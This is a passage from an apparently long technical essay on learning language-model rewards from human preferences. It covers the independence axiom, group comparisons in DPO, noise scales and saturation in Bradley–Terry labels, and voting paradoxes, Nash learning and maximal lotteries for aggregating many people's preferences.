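| Q mixed equally with R | 1% | 60 |

She prefers P to Q because Q exceeds the limit. When P and Q are each mixed equally with R, both mixtures are within the limit, and she prefers the one that contains Q.

### Is it reasonable to break independence?

Bowling and colleagues defend independence with a choice between two coins that have the same probability of landing heads. Both coins yield chocolate on tails, but on heads one yields an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the apple coin, whatever the probability of heads, because the coins differ only in which fruit she gets on heads.

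This is convincing for the coins because only one of the outcomes happens, but both tenants get an answer. Mixing (A, A) and (B, B) prompt by prompt can produce a yes for one tenant and a no for the other, which neither original model does, so the office has a good reason to dislike the mixture. Bowling and colleagues apply independence to lotteries over whole histories, from beginning to end. On that reading, the two-situation task from Abel and colleagues satisfies independence but breaks a separate condition that Bowling and colleagues need for a reward that ignores the past.

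The two friends are a harder case if they play only one game. The model gives just one answer, the user says she is indifferent between the two possible answers, and the coin argument seems to apply in full. A defender of independence would reply that she must care about something besides who goes first, such as whether the choice was fair, and that a complete description of the outcome would include it. This reply preserves independence, but the response score r(x, y) can't express her preference, because "B, chosen fairly" and "B, chosen out of habit" are the same text and must get the same score.

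The argument is strongest against the limit on dangerous answers. A developer who chooses the mixture of Q and R knows that whenever the mixture answers as Q would, she would rather have had P. She may still have good reason to keep the limit, such as a regulator imposing it. But if she chose 1% herself because she had never worked out how bad a dangerous answer is, she would do better to estimate that and drop the limit.

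Completeness, like independence, is a demanding condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that a reward function can't encode goals that allow incomparable options or values with no common measure. Someone violates completeness if she can't say whether a more candid model is better or worse than a kinder one, and doesn't think they are equally good. No labelling method will find a score that represents her preference, because she doesn't have a complete ranking.

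### Scoring pairs, batches and conversations

For most of the examples, a score that covers more than one response can express the preference. The housing office can score pairs of answers, with 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. A model's average score is the probability that the tenants get the same answer, which is highest for (A, A) and (B, B). For the two friends, the developer can draw two responses to the same prompt and award 1 if they differ. A model that gives A with probability p scores 2p(1 − p) on average, which is 0 for either constant model, 0.42 at p = 0.3 and its maximum of 0.5 at p = 0.5.

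Scoring whole conversations solves a related problem. A third error may harm a user more than the first, in which case the total harm can't be found by scoring each error separately and adding the scores. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard formulas for risk aversion, applied to an agent's total reward, can be rewritten as a Markov reward, as long as each step counts for at least half as much as the one before it. A score for the whole conversation can include such effects directly. Bowling and colleagues show that if preferences over complete histories meet the usual four conditions, a score for histories exists, and the reward for each new step can be the change in that score. That reward may depend on everything that came before, so computing it can require remembering the full history.

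Larger units take more work to label. A developer who wants to check consistency between any two of 1,000 prompts has 499,500 pairs to judge, and each judgement requires reading more text. Detecting rare events requires far larger units. If a model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 responses, a batch of 100 will contain no such error 99% of the time. Checking that the error rate stays below a limit requires something close to evaluating the whole model.

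A developer can also keep several scores and combine them only at the level of the model. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that maximise one reward while holding another above a threshold, and sketch how to train for any goal that varies smoothly with several average rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any collection of acceptable policies can be characterised by some set of rewards, provided that the policies don't choose at random. Keeping several scores avoids labelling huge batches, but each score still needs a consistent scale across prompts. For example, a developer has to add up gains across a group's prompts to work out how well a model serves that group.

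### Training on groups of responses

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adapted DPO to labels that compare groups of responses to the same prompt. Its method, mDPO, replaces the two responses in the Bradley–Terry formula with two groups. A variant, mIPO, instead trains towards a fixed gap between the groups' scores.

The method starts with a reward for a whole group, which could in principle value variety for its own sake. But the model draws each response separately, and the training formula replaces a group's reward with the average of its members' rewards. An average, like a sum, can't reward variety itself. If the prompt asks for a random number, for example, no scores for 3 and 7 can make the pair {3, 7} score higher than both {3, 3} and {7, 7}. The method can still learn that the losing groups contain too many 7s and make 7 less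 likely. This correction works well when the losing groups share the model's existing bias, much like the adjustment of β · log 4 for the two friends.

The random-number experiment used Llama 3-8B, which strongly favoured 7 before this training. Wang and colleagues built about 3,000 pairs of groups, in which the winning group's numbers were evenly spread and the losing group's were not. On 100 test prompts, mDPO gave a more even spread than ordinary DPO 80% of the time, and mIPO beat its single-response counterpart 95% of the time. Ordinary DPO had beaten the baseline model on 99% of prompts, so comparing groups improved on a method that already removed much of the bias. All these methods also included a term that directly raised the probability of the winning numbers, which may account for part of the gain.

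For images, the winning groups showed people in various occupations, balanced by race and gender. The measure was the chance that two images drawn at random from a model's output differ, which for gender is at most 0.5. The original image model scored 0.110, DPO 0.283 and mDPO 0.353. Training the model only to imitate the balanced images gave 0.318, so most of the improvement didn't depend on comparisons. For short stories, the distance from an even spread of genres fell from 0.170 with DPO to 0.142 with mDPO on groups of five, and from 0.125 to 0.050 for the mIPO variant.

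In all three experiments, Wang and colleagues decided in advance which groups should win. The results show that models can be trained on such preferences, but not how reliably or quickly people would report them.

Apart from capturing diversity, comparing groups of responses can reduce the effect of noisy labels. In a test of general instruction-following, Wang and colleagues labelled every response from a larger model as better than every response from a smaller one, which is often wrong for a single pair but more likely to be right for the average of a group. Training on groups of two or three beat training on single responses. The advantage disappeared when they used GPT-4o's judgments of the groups, which they treated as noise-free labels. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) also argues for comparing sets of responses on statistical grounds, and proves that using more accepted and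 rejected responses per prompt reduces bias in incidental features such as length. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) aims at a distribution over responses for its own sake, but takes that distribution from the range of opinions within a group of people.

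## When repeated choices reveal how much better one response is

The clinic and comedy developers in the impossibility proof always choose the same way, so their labels show only which response each of them prefers. A real person who compares the same two responses on several different days may choose differently, and she will usually change her mind more often when the responses are close in value. How often she changes her mind is therefore evidence of how much better one response is. The case of a single evaluator whose preference over models does come down to a sum of response scores shows how much this evidence can reveal.

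### One noise scale on every prompt

If she prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability P, we can turn the Bradley–Terry formula round to find the gap in reward:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(P / (1 − P)).

The right-hand side is the log odds of her choice. If the formula holds on every prompt, an improvement she chooses 95% of the time (a gap of 3) is worth three times as much as one she chooses 73% of the time (a gap of 1), even when the two improvements are on different prompts.

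The formula sets her noise scale to 1. This scale measures how random her choices are relative to differences in reward. If it were 5 on every prompt, each log odds would be a fifth of the true gap in reward. Dividing every gap by the same number doesn't change the ranking of models, by Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness theorem. So if Bradley–Terry is true with the same noise scale on every prompt, enough repeated choices determine the best model in any feasible set, once the developer weights each prompt by how often it comes up.

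*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proves a version of this for DPO. Once the number of labelled comparisons, n, is large enough, the trained model falls short of the best possible value of the penalised objective by at most a constant divided by n. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the network can express the best model, and that the labelled pairs cover every difference between responses that affects the model.

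This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem assumes deterministic labels. If the clinic and comedy developers chose with some randomness, their datasets would differ. The clinic developer's gap on the medical prompt is 100, so with a noise scale of 1 she would pick the correct answer practically every time. The comedy developer's gap is 0.1, so she would pick it 52.5% of the time, and her chance of picking it ten times in a row is about 1 in 630. An evaluator who makes more mistakes when the gap is smaller therefore reveals more about her preference over models than one who never makes mistakes.

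The gap we infer between two responses depends on the distribution we assume for her mistakes. As Sun and colleagues explain, Bradley–Terry follows if the errors in comparing two responses have a logistic distribution, while a normal distribution gives Thurstone's older model. Both distributions put responses in the same order, but they imply different relative sizes for the gaps between them. Suppose she prefers the better response 73.1% of the time on one prompt and 99.91% of the time on another. The larger gap is 7 times the smaller one with logistic errors, but only about 5 times with normal errors. If one language model offers the larger improvement and a rival offers six of the smaller ones, then of these two distributions, only the logistic makes the first model better.

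Repeated choices can test the assumption. If she prefers a to b and b to c, each 73.1% of the time, she should prefer a to c 88.1% of the time if her errors are logistic and 89.1% if they are normal. Telling these two rates apart would take thousands of labels.

### When the noise differs between prompts

Assuming that the noise scale is the same on every prompt is a strong assumption, even for one person. She may choose confidently between two photo captions but hesitate between two answers about a drug interaction because she finds pharmacology difficult, even though the drug answer matters far more.

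Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, allow for this by writing the choice probability as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / q(x)),

where q(x) is the noise scale on prompt x. Multiplying the rewards and the noise on one prompt by the same number changes none of her choice probabilities. Her choices therefore reveal only the gap divided by the noise.

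Suppose the better drug answer is worth 10 units more than the worse one and her noise scale on that prompt is 10, while the better caption is worth 1 unit more and her noise scale is 1. She picks the better response 73% of the time in both cases, because the ratio of the difference in value to the noise scale is the same. If one model improves the drug answer and another improves two captions like this one, the log odds add up to 1 for the first model and 2 for the second. A developer who chose the model with the higher total would gain 2 units instead of 10, and collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

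Gaps on the same prompt keep their relative sizes, because they are all divided by the same q(x). The developer still doesn't know the separate factor a(x) for each prompt, which lotteries over responses also fail to determine and which here equals 1/q(x). Penalised training therefore keeps the model closest to its starting point on the prompts where the evaluator is most erratic. This caution may be sensible when there are few labels, but even when there are enough to make clear which answer is better, training still changes the model less on the drug prompt because the evaluator found it hard. If the noise can also differ between pairs of responses to the same prompt, the choices determine only the order of the responses, not the relative sizes of the gaps.

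### Adding strength labels to estimate the noise

Khorasani and colleagues try to correct for varying noise with extra information. They use HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets in which annotators also rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. A strength of k becomes a margin of τk, where τ is a constant, and training pushes the model's reward gap to exceed that margin. They compare two losses:

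- whole-residual: −log σ((gap − τk) / q(x))
- advantage-only: −log σ(gap / q(x) − τk)

In the whole-residual loss, "much better" means the same amount of reward on every prompt, and noise only changes how sharply training penalises a reward gap that misses its margin. In the advantage-only loss, "much better" means a gap that is large relative to the noise, so a noisier prompt needs a larger gap. Only the whole-residual loss gives a common scale across prompts, and that scale comes from the strength labels, not from the choices.

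They also prove when known margins can separate the noise from the rewards on a prompt. Given the scores (gap − margin)/q(x), q(x) can be determined exactly when no set of values for the responses would reproduce all the margins as differences. Suppose the margins are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for a over c. Values of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c reproduce them, so the scores don't determine q(x). If the margin for a over c is 3 instead, no values reproduce all three margins. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third then cancels the unknown rewards and leaves 1/q(x).

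Prompts in real datasets almost never meet this condition. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data do, and 22,112 have only one pair of responses. None of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 meet it. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a network to predict q(x) from features of the prompt. They first train five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and compare each model's reward gaps on the remaining prompts with the margins there. The network tends to assign more noise where the gaps are smaller than the margins and less where they are larger, and the values it assigns are always between 1/2 and 2. These values may reflect difficult tasks or the auxiliary models' errors rather than the evaluator's noise, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that differences in how much response length varies can produce them too. Their final version divides each response's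 log probability ratio by the response's length.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, then used a separate reward model to compare the trained model's responses with those of an ordinary DPO model on 800 prompts. All four versions below include the margins, and the noise-adjusted ones use the whole-residual loss.

| Win rate against DPO | Same noise scale everywhere | Learned noise scale |
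|---|---|---|
| No length adjustment | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| Length adjustment | 56.6% | 65.3% |

The learned scale adds about 1 point without the length adjustment and almost 9 with it. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions judged here by GPT-4.1, it raised the length-adjusted version's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo's answers from 17.8% to 21.6%. These gains are sizeable, but they come from a single training run per method. They are also weak evidence about trade-offs between prompts, because a win rate counts a better caption and a better answer about a drug equally. The judge's average score also rose, but that average is only as reliable as the judge's own scale across prompts.

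### Saturation

Even with constant noise, choice frequencies stop being informative about how much better one response is when it is clearly better. With a noise scale of 1 and a gap of 7, the evaluator picks the worse response about once in 1,100 choices. With a gap of 100, she would practically never pick it. Whitfill and Slocum use this to argue against inferring importance from choice frequencies, because people will almost always reject both an obvious spelling error and dangerous medical advice.

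Suppose the spelling error has a gap of 7 and the medical error a gap of 100, and she compares each pair 1,000 times. There is a 40% chance that she never reverses herself on the spelling, in which case the two records are identical. 1,000 choices without a reversal show, with 95% confidence, only that the gap is above about 5.8. If she also hits the wrong button once in 100 choices, whatever the stakes, no response can win more than 99% of the time, and every large gap appears to be about 4.6.

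Sun and colleagues' error bounds show the same problem. To turn an error in an estimated probability P into an error in reward, they divide by roughly P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an even choice but about 0.0009 when P is 99.91%. Their recommendation to compare responses that are fairly close in reward is good statistical advice, but the gaps that matter most to a developer are often large.

In principle she could measure a large gap in small steps. Fifty 2-unit steps would link the dangerous answer to the correct one, and with 100 labels per step, her estimate of the total would usually be within about 4 units of the true gap of 100. But someone would have to write 49 intermediate answers, each slightly less dangerous than the last, and the noise would have to be the same at every step.

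Choices in HelpSteer3 show signs of saturation. Khorasani and colleagues took pairs where every annotator but one was known to agree on the better response, and checked whether the remaining annotator chose it too. The remaining annotator did so 96.4% of the time when the others' average preference was weak, and 100% of the time when it was medium or strong, over about 1,900 and 2,100 judgements respectively. These choices came from different people rather than from one person choosing repeatedly, and restricting the sample to pairs with near-unanimous labels raises agreement. Still, the direction of the choice no longer distinguished medium from strong preferences, while the annotators' strength ratings did. The time people take to choose might also distinguish them.

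### One label per pair

Most preference datasets contain far fewer than 1,000 labels per pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, which had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. A single label can't show how often people prefer one response to the other, so any information about how much better it is has to come from the reward model's generalization across pairs.

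Liu, Shi and Sun describe a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the prompt and response. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model is then a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features, so pairs that differ in the same way act as repeats of the same comparison. For example, if the only difference in each of 1,000 pairs is that one response corrects a dosage error, and the evaluator picks the corrected response in 880 of them, the regression gives the correction a value of about 2.

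This works if pairs that the network doesn't separate have the same gap and the same noise. Suppose half of those pairs concern insulin, where she picks the correction 500 times out of 500, and half concern vitamins, where she picks it 380 times out of 500. The network then gives both a gap of 2. The true vitamin gap is about 1.2, while the insulin gap could be anything above about 5.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model's estimates of reward differences approach the true ones as the data grow, even with one comparison per response. They assume the same logistic noise on every prompt, a reward that varies smoothly with the network's numerical representation of the text, and choice probabilities that are rarely close to 0 or 1. Saturation violates the last assumption. The guaranteed rate is also much slower when the representation has many dimensions. LLaMA 7B's has 4,096,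 and with moderate values for the theorem's other constants, a thousand times more data would shrink the main term of the bound by less than 1%. Reward models learn far faster than that worst case, presumably because preferences depend on many fewer features. The evidence that they recover the scale of reward differences is therefore their performance in practice, not the theorem, and they can rank responses well while getting the sizes of those differences wrong.

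### Repeated labels, cross-prompt comparisons and comparisons of improvements

The developer's simplest option is to collect repeated labels on the same pair, so that her estimate doesn't rely on generalization. A hundred labels on a pair with a gap of 1 will usually estimate that gap to within about 0.45. But the evaluator may remember her earlier answers, and then the labels aren't independent. Repeated labels also don't help with saturation, or with noise that varies between prompts.

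Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses to different prompts because two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes the label unreliable. If the values of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution whose spread equals the annotator's noise scale, 67.5% of labels will be correct, compared with 77.8% if the spread is twice as large. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more. Their theorem assumes that the values on each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, with the same shape for every prompt but a centre and spread that can vary. It also assumes that annotators become more accurate as the gap between two responses' values grows, at a diminishing rate. Under these assumptions, labels for random pairs from different prompts are at least as accurate, on average, as labels for random pairs from the same prompt.

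They tested this with 40,000 labels from simulated annotators, made by adding random error to an existing reward model's scores. They trained new reward models on these labels and used each one to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Labels across prompts led to better picks with all six language models tested. The benefit was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar, middling quality, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten.

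A person may not be able to compare a limerick with an answer about a drug dose, but a simulated annotator can do so as easily as it compares two limericks, because it gives every response a score. The test also measured how well the reward models choose among responses to one prompt, which doesn't require a common scale across prompts.

The larger problem is that labels comparing responses across prompts rank how good the responses are, but don't show how much better one is than another. Suppose one evaluator values a flawless limerick at 10, a flawed one at 9, a correct dose at 8 and a wrong dose at 0. Another values them at 10, 3, 2 and 1. Both rank the four responses in the same order, so their error-free labels would be identical. But correcting the dose and correcting the limerick are worth 8 and 1 to the first evaluator, and 1 and 7 to the second, so the two want different models.

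Labels across prompts can also change when the best model doesn't. If we add 20 to both of the first evaluator's dose values, her preference over models stays the same, but she now ranks a wrong dose above a flawless limerick.

Her random errors could in theory reveal the relative sizes of the improvements. If her noise is the same whenever she compares a limerick with a dose answer, correcting the dose and correcting the limerick each shift the log odds of her choice, and the ratio of the shifts is the ratio of the improvements. This would work even if her noise differed between comparing two limericks and comparing two dose answers. But it assumes that her comparisons across prompts reflect importance. People asked whether a limerick is better than a dose answer probably judge each against a good answer to its own prompt, and the ratio would then compare quality, not importance.

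A more direct approach is to ask which of two improvements is larger. The evaluator sees the flawed and flawless limericks, and the wrong and correct doses, and says which correction she would rather have. Her answer gives the sign of

[r(x, y′) − r(x, y)] − [r(z, w′) − r(z, w)],

where x and z are the two prompts, and y′ and w′ are the better responses. Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness theorem shows why this is the right quantity. An amount added to every response on one prompt cancels inside its bracket, and a change of unit across all prompts doesn't affect the sign. The answer therefore depends only on her preference over models.

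One such label would distinguish the clinic developer, who would rather fix the medical error, from the comedy developer, who would rather fix the spelling. It also helps with saturation, because an evaluator who always rejects both a spelling error and a dangerous one can still say which she would fix first. Varying noise does little harm as long as she picks the larger improvement more often than not, because only the majority choice matters.

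Ranking single improvements is not always enough, however. In the three-prompt example, the medical correction ranks first whether it is worth 100 or 0.3, but at 0.3 the other two together outweigh it. The evaluator would also have to compare groups of improvements, or place each improvement on a scale with equal steps. Sorting 1,000 improvements by size requires roughly 10,000 comparisons, and the evaluator has to read two prompts and four responses for each.

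The table below assumes unlimited labels from one evaluator who meets the four conditions, and a developer who knows how often each prompt comes up.

| Type of data | Assumption about her choices | What it identifies | Does the best model follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on the same prompt | No errors | Order of responses on each prompt | Only if the choice involves no trade-offs that depend on sizes |
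| Pairs on the same prompt, repeated | Bradley–Terry, one noise scale | Differences on a common scale | Yes, though large gaps need impractically many labels |
| Pairs on the same prompt, repeated | Bradley–Terry, noise varies by prompt | Differences divided by q(x) | Not when prompts trade off against each other, unless q(x) is known |
| Pairs on the same prompt, repeated | Noise varies by pair | Order of responses on each prompt | Same as for error-free labels |
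| Many pairs, one label each | Bradley–Terry, one noise scale, and correct generalization by the reward model | Differences on a common scale | Yes, with the same difficulty over large gaps |
| Pairs from different prompts | No errors | One order of levels for all responses | Not in general |
| Pairs from different prompts, repeated | Bradley–Terry, one noise scale, levels judged by importance | Differences on a common scale | Yes, with the same difficulty over large gaps |
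| Pairs of single improvements | Larger improvement chosen more often than not | Order of improvements across prompts | Yes if the models differ by one improvement each way; otherwise she may need to compare bundles |

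## Voting on responses and voting on models

So far, a single evaluator has given all the comparisons. When many people give them, the best model can depend on whether they vote on responses or on whole models, even if everyone has consistent preferences and nobody makes mistakes.

### A majority of votes and a majority of people

Suppose five people compare models X and Y on three prompts. Each person weighs the prompts equally, so she prefers the model that gives her the better response on more of them.

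| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| Person 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| Person 3 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| Person 4 | X | X | X | X |
| Person 5 | X | X | X | X |
| Majority | X | X | X | Y |

X wins each of the three prompts by 3 votes to 2, so it gets 9 of the 15 votes, or 60%. But three of the five people prefer Y. Persons 4 and 5 vote for X on all three prompts, one more than X needs to be the model they prefer. The other three people each vote for Y on two prompts and X on one.

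*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same pattern of votes on three yes-or-no issues. The pattern is an example of the Ostrogorski paradox, in which a package made up of the majority's choice on each issue loses a vote against some other package. It is also an example of Anscombe's paradox, a narrower case in which the package loses to its exact opposite, as X loses to Y here. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in 1976.

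If we add two prompts on which all five people prefer X's response, we get the Ostrogorski paradox without Anscombe's. Everyone now prefers X to Y, since even persons 1, 2 and 3 prefer X's responses on three of the five prompts. But a third model that gives Y's responses to the original prompts and X's to the new ones would beat X by 3 votes to 2. This matters to a developer only if training can produce the third model.

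*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) treats the table as an election for three seats. Party X wins all three if voters fill each seat separately, but party Y wins if they elect one party to fill every seat. Choosing a model is like electing one party for every seat, while the usual preference data are like votes on separate seats.

Those votes may not show that a conflict exists. Suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 preferred X on every prompt and persons 4 and 5 preferred Y on every prompt. X would again win each prompt by 3 to 2, but three of the five people would prefer X overall. A developer who pools the labels without recording who gave them can't distinguish this group from the previous one. Neither can a developer who asks each person about only one prompt, however many people take part.

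### When the two majorities must agree

If X gets at least three-quarters of all votes, a majority of people can't prefer Y. Anyone who prefers Y must favour it on more than half the prompts. If more than half the people preferred Y, it would get more than half of half the votes, which is over a quarter. The mathematician Carl Wagner published this rule of three-fourths in 1983.

The threshold can't be much lower. With 101 people and 101 prompts, suppose 51 people favour X on 50 prompts each and the other 50 favour it on all 101. X then gets 74.5% of the votes, but a majority of people prefer Y. To rule out the Ostrogorski paradox as well, X needs three-quarters of the votes on every prompt, not just on average. The same argument then applies to whichever prompts a rival model answers differently. Even the 65.3% win rate over ordinary DPO that Khorasani and colleagues report, as judged by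 a reward model, would be too low.

A condition called single-switch preferences rules out the paradoxes by restricting the pattern of disagreement rather than the size of the majority. Suppose X is the more cautious model, and each person prefers it on every prompt at or above some level of risk. Then everyone who prefers X on the least risky prompt also prefers it on all the others. So if a majority prefers X on the least risky prompt, that same majority prefers X on every prompt, and therefore overall.

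The full condition also allows people who favour X only up to some level of risk, and it lets us swap the two models' labels on some prompts before ordering the prompts. Each person must change sides at most once along the line. Baharav and colleagues show that if this condition holds and everyone gives the issues the same weights, no package can beat the one made up of majority choices. The preferences in the table violate the condition in any order, because they contain one of two small patterns that always violate it.

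A program can check the condition quickly, but it is unlikely to hold for general chat. People disagree about tone, length, politics and much else, and there is no reason for all these disagreements to line up along one scale. Baharav and colleagues find that the chance that random preferences meet the condition falls to zero as the numbers of voters and issues grow.

A third condition limits how much people differ from each other. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer cite a result showing that Anscombe's paradox can't occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41.4% of the issues. The table doesn't meet this condition, because Persons 1 and 2 disagree on two of the three prompts.

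### Prompts of unequal importance

Suppose instead that some prompts in the table matter more than others, and that everyone agrees on their weights. The paradox remains as long as each prompt carries less than half the total weight. If prompt 1 carries more than half, person 1 prefers X, so X wins by 3 to 2 among people as well.

Baharav and colleagues study weights that everyone shares and weights that differ from person to person. With shared weights, there is always a package that at least as many people support as oppose and that agrees with the majority choices on more than half of the total weight. So a developer who wants majority support can still follow the prompt-by-prompt votes on more than half of the prompts, weighted by importance, provided training can produce such a package.

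With personal weights there is no such guarantee. Suppose there are two prompts, one medical and one about style, and all five people prefer X's response on style. On the medical prompt, persons 4 and 5 prefer X's response and the other three prefer Y's. Persons 4 and 5 each put 90% of their weight on the medical prompt, and the other three each put 55% on it. If we count votes by weight, X wins the medical prompt by 1.8 to 1.65. But the three who prefer Y's medical response each care more about that prompt than about style, so a majority will oppose any model that gives X's medical response. Every model with majority support therefore departs from the weighted majority on a prompt that carries 69% of the average weight. Baharav and colleagues use this construction to show that this share can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

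The rule of three-fourths still holds with personal weights. Anscombe's paradox can't occur if at least three-quarters of the total weight, added up over people and prompts, is on the side of the weighted majority. But applying the rule requires knowing how much each person cares about each prompt, which her votes on responses don't reveal.

### The preference between models in Nash learning

Some training methods start from a definition of when people prefer one model to another. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two responses to a prompt x and estimates P(y ≻ y′ | x), the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. It doesn't have to give each response a score of its own, so it doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. They then define the preference between two language models, π and π′, as

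P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′ | x),

where x is a prompt drawn at random, y is π's response to it, and y′ is the response of π′. In other words, it is the chance that a response from one model beats a response from the other. The aim is to find the model whose lowest such score against any rival is as high as possible.

This turns training into a game between two players, who each choose a model and try to produce the preferred response. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching to a different model. In training, the current model and an opponent, such as a blend of the current and starting models, answer the same prompt. The current model's reward is the estimated chance that its response is preferred. A penalty keeps it close to the starting model, as in ordinary preference training.

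In the table, X has a 60% chance of winning on each prompt, so P(X ≻ Y) = 0.6. But only 40% of people prefer X. Nash learning averages the votes over people and prompts. To find the share of people who prefer X, we would have to work out which model each person prefers and then count people. When the feasible set includes every combination of responses, Nash learning chooses X, because X gives the response that the majority prefers on every prompt.

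The definition also does not solve the problem of trade-offs between prompts. In the example of the dangerous medical error, model B wins two of the three prompts. If the developer's own choices are the only data and the prompts are equally common, P(B ≻ A) = 2/3, even though she prefers model A. So when Munos and colleagues write that one policy is preferred to another, they mean that it wins more often, which does not imply that anyone would choose it.

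### Cycles and maximal lotteries

Nash learning was designed partly for cases where no reward function can represent the majority's choices. Suppose a user asks for a joke and there are three candidate responses.

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C |
| 35% | B, C, A |
| 25% | C, A, B |

Sixty-five percent of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. Each person has a consistent ranking, but no response beats every other in a majority vote, so there is no Condorcet winner. No set of rewards can reproduce the three results, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

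A model that always tells the same joke will lose to a model that always tells the joke that beats it. But no model choosing among these jokes can beat one that tells A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30% in more than half of comparisons. Against a rival that always tells A, this mixed model wins 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 50% of the time, counting identical jokes as half a win. It also wins 50% of the time against a rival that always tells B or one that always tells C.

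This mixture is a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses whose average majority margin against every other distribution is at least zero. The majority margin between two responses is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently studied them in more detail in 1984. Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning on a single prompt without a penalty finds the maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends these lotteries for training language models because they need only pairwise comparisons, which developers already collect.

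Munos and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium can reflect the diversity of human preferences better than the response with the highest reward. Their example has three types of people and three responses. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium gives the responses probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. A model that only maximised a Bradley–Terry reward would always give one response, and a small change in the population would make it switch to another. But with the usual penalty, the trained model would also change gradually, since the rewards are almost equal.

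A maximal lottery doesn't generally represent people in proportion to their numbers. In the joke example, B is the favourite of 35% of people but gets 20% of the probability, while C is the favourite of 25% and gets 30%. When one response beats all the others, it gets all the probability, even if a large minority ranks it last. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) gives an example in which 600 of 900 voters rank one option first and the other 300 rank it last, and the maximal lottery gives that option a probability of 1.

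*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when people's rankings are random, the chance that some responses form a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This is weak evidence about real prompts because people's rankings are far from random, since nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to gibberish. A cycle among mediocre responses also does no harm if another response beats them all.

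Cycles can also arise between models when no single prompt has one. In the first table, each prompt has only two responses, so no prompt can have a cycle. But suppose a third model, a compromise, gives X's responses to prompts 1 and 2 and Y's response to prompt 3. X beats the compromise by 3 to 2, since they differ only on prompt 3. The compromise beats Y by 2 to 1, with persons 1 and 2 indifferent. Y beats X by 3 to 2, which completes the cycle.

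*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) traces Condorcet's and Ostrogorski's paradoxes to the same cause. Each person's answers to several questions obey a rule, but the majority's answers break it. In the joke example, the rule is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In the first table, the rule is that anyone who favours X on two prompts prefers X overall. Grandi proves that majority answers always obey a rule if it can be broken down into conditions that each link at most two questions. Neither of these rules can be broken down that way, because each links at least three questions.

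### Ranking whole policies

Another approach starts with each person's preferences over whole models. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, do this for systems that act over many steps. They assume that each person has her own reward function and ranks policies by their average reward. The developer can't have everyone rank all the policies and then apply an ordinary voting rule, because there are too many policies to list, and infinitely many if we include those that choose at random.

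They measure ranks by volume. We can describe every policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a geometric space. A person's rank for a policy is the fraction of that space filled by policies she likes less. If she gives a policy a rank of 0.8, she prefers it to 80% of all policies.

In the five-person example, a policy is defined by three numbers, the probabilities of giving X's response to each prompt. The policies therefore form a cube, with X and Y at opposite corners. X gives person 1 her preferred response on one prompt out of three. A policy picked at random from the cube has a one in six chance of doing worse for her than X, so her rank for X is 1/6. The other ranks are calculated the same way.

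| Policy | Persons 1, 2 and 3 | Persons 4 and 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 each | 1 each | 2.5 |
| Y | 5/6 each | 0 each | 2.5 |
| Compromise (X's responses to prompts 1 and 2, Y's to prompt 3) | 5/6, 5/6 and 0 | 5/6 each | 3.33 |
| Coin toss between X's and Y's response on every prompt | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 2.5 |

The developer can now use voting rules that were designed for short lists of candidates:

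- The Borda count adds up the ranks. It puts the compromise well ahead of X and Y, which tie.
- In approval voting, each person approves every policy she ranks above some threshold. With a threshold of 80%, four people approve the compromise. With a threshold of 90%, X wins with the approval of persons 4 and 5.
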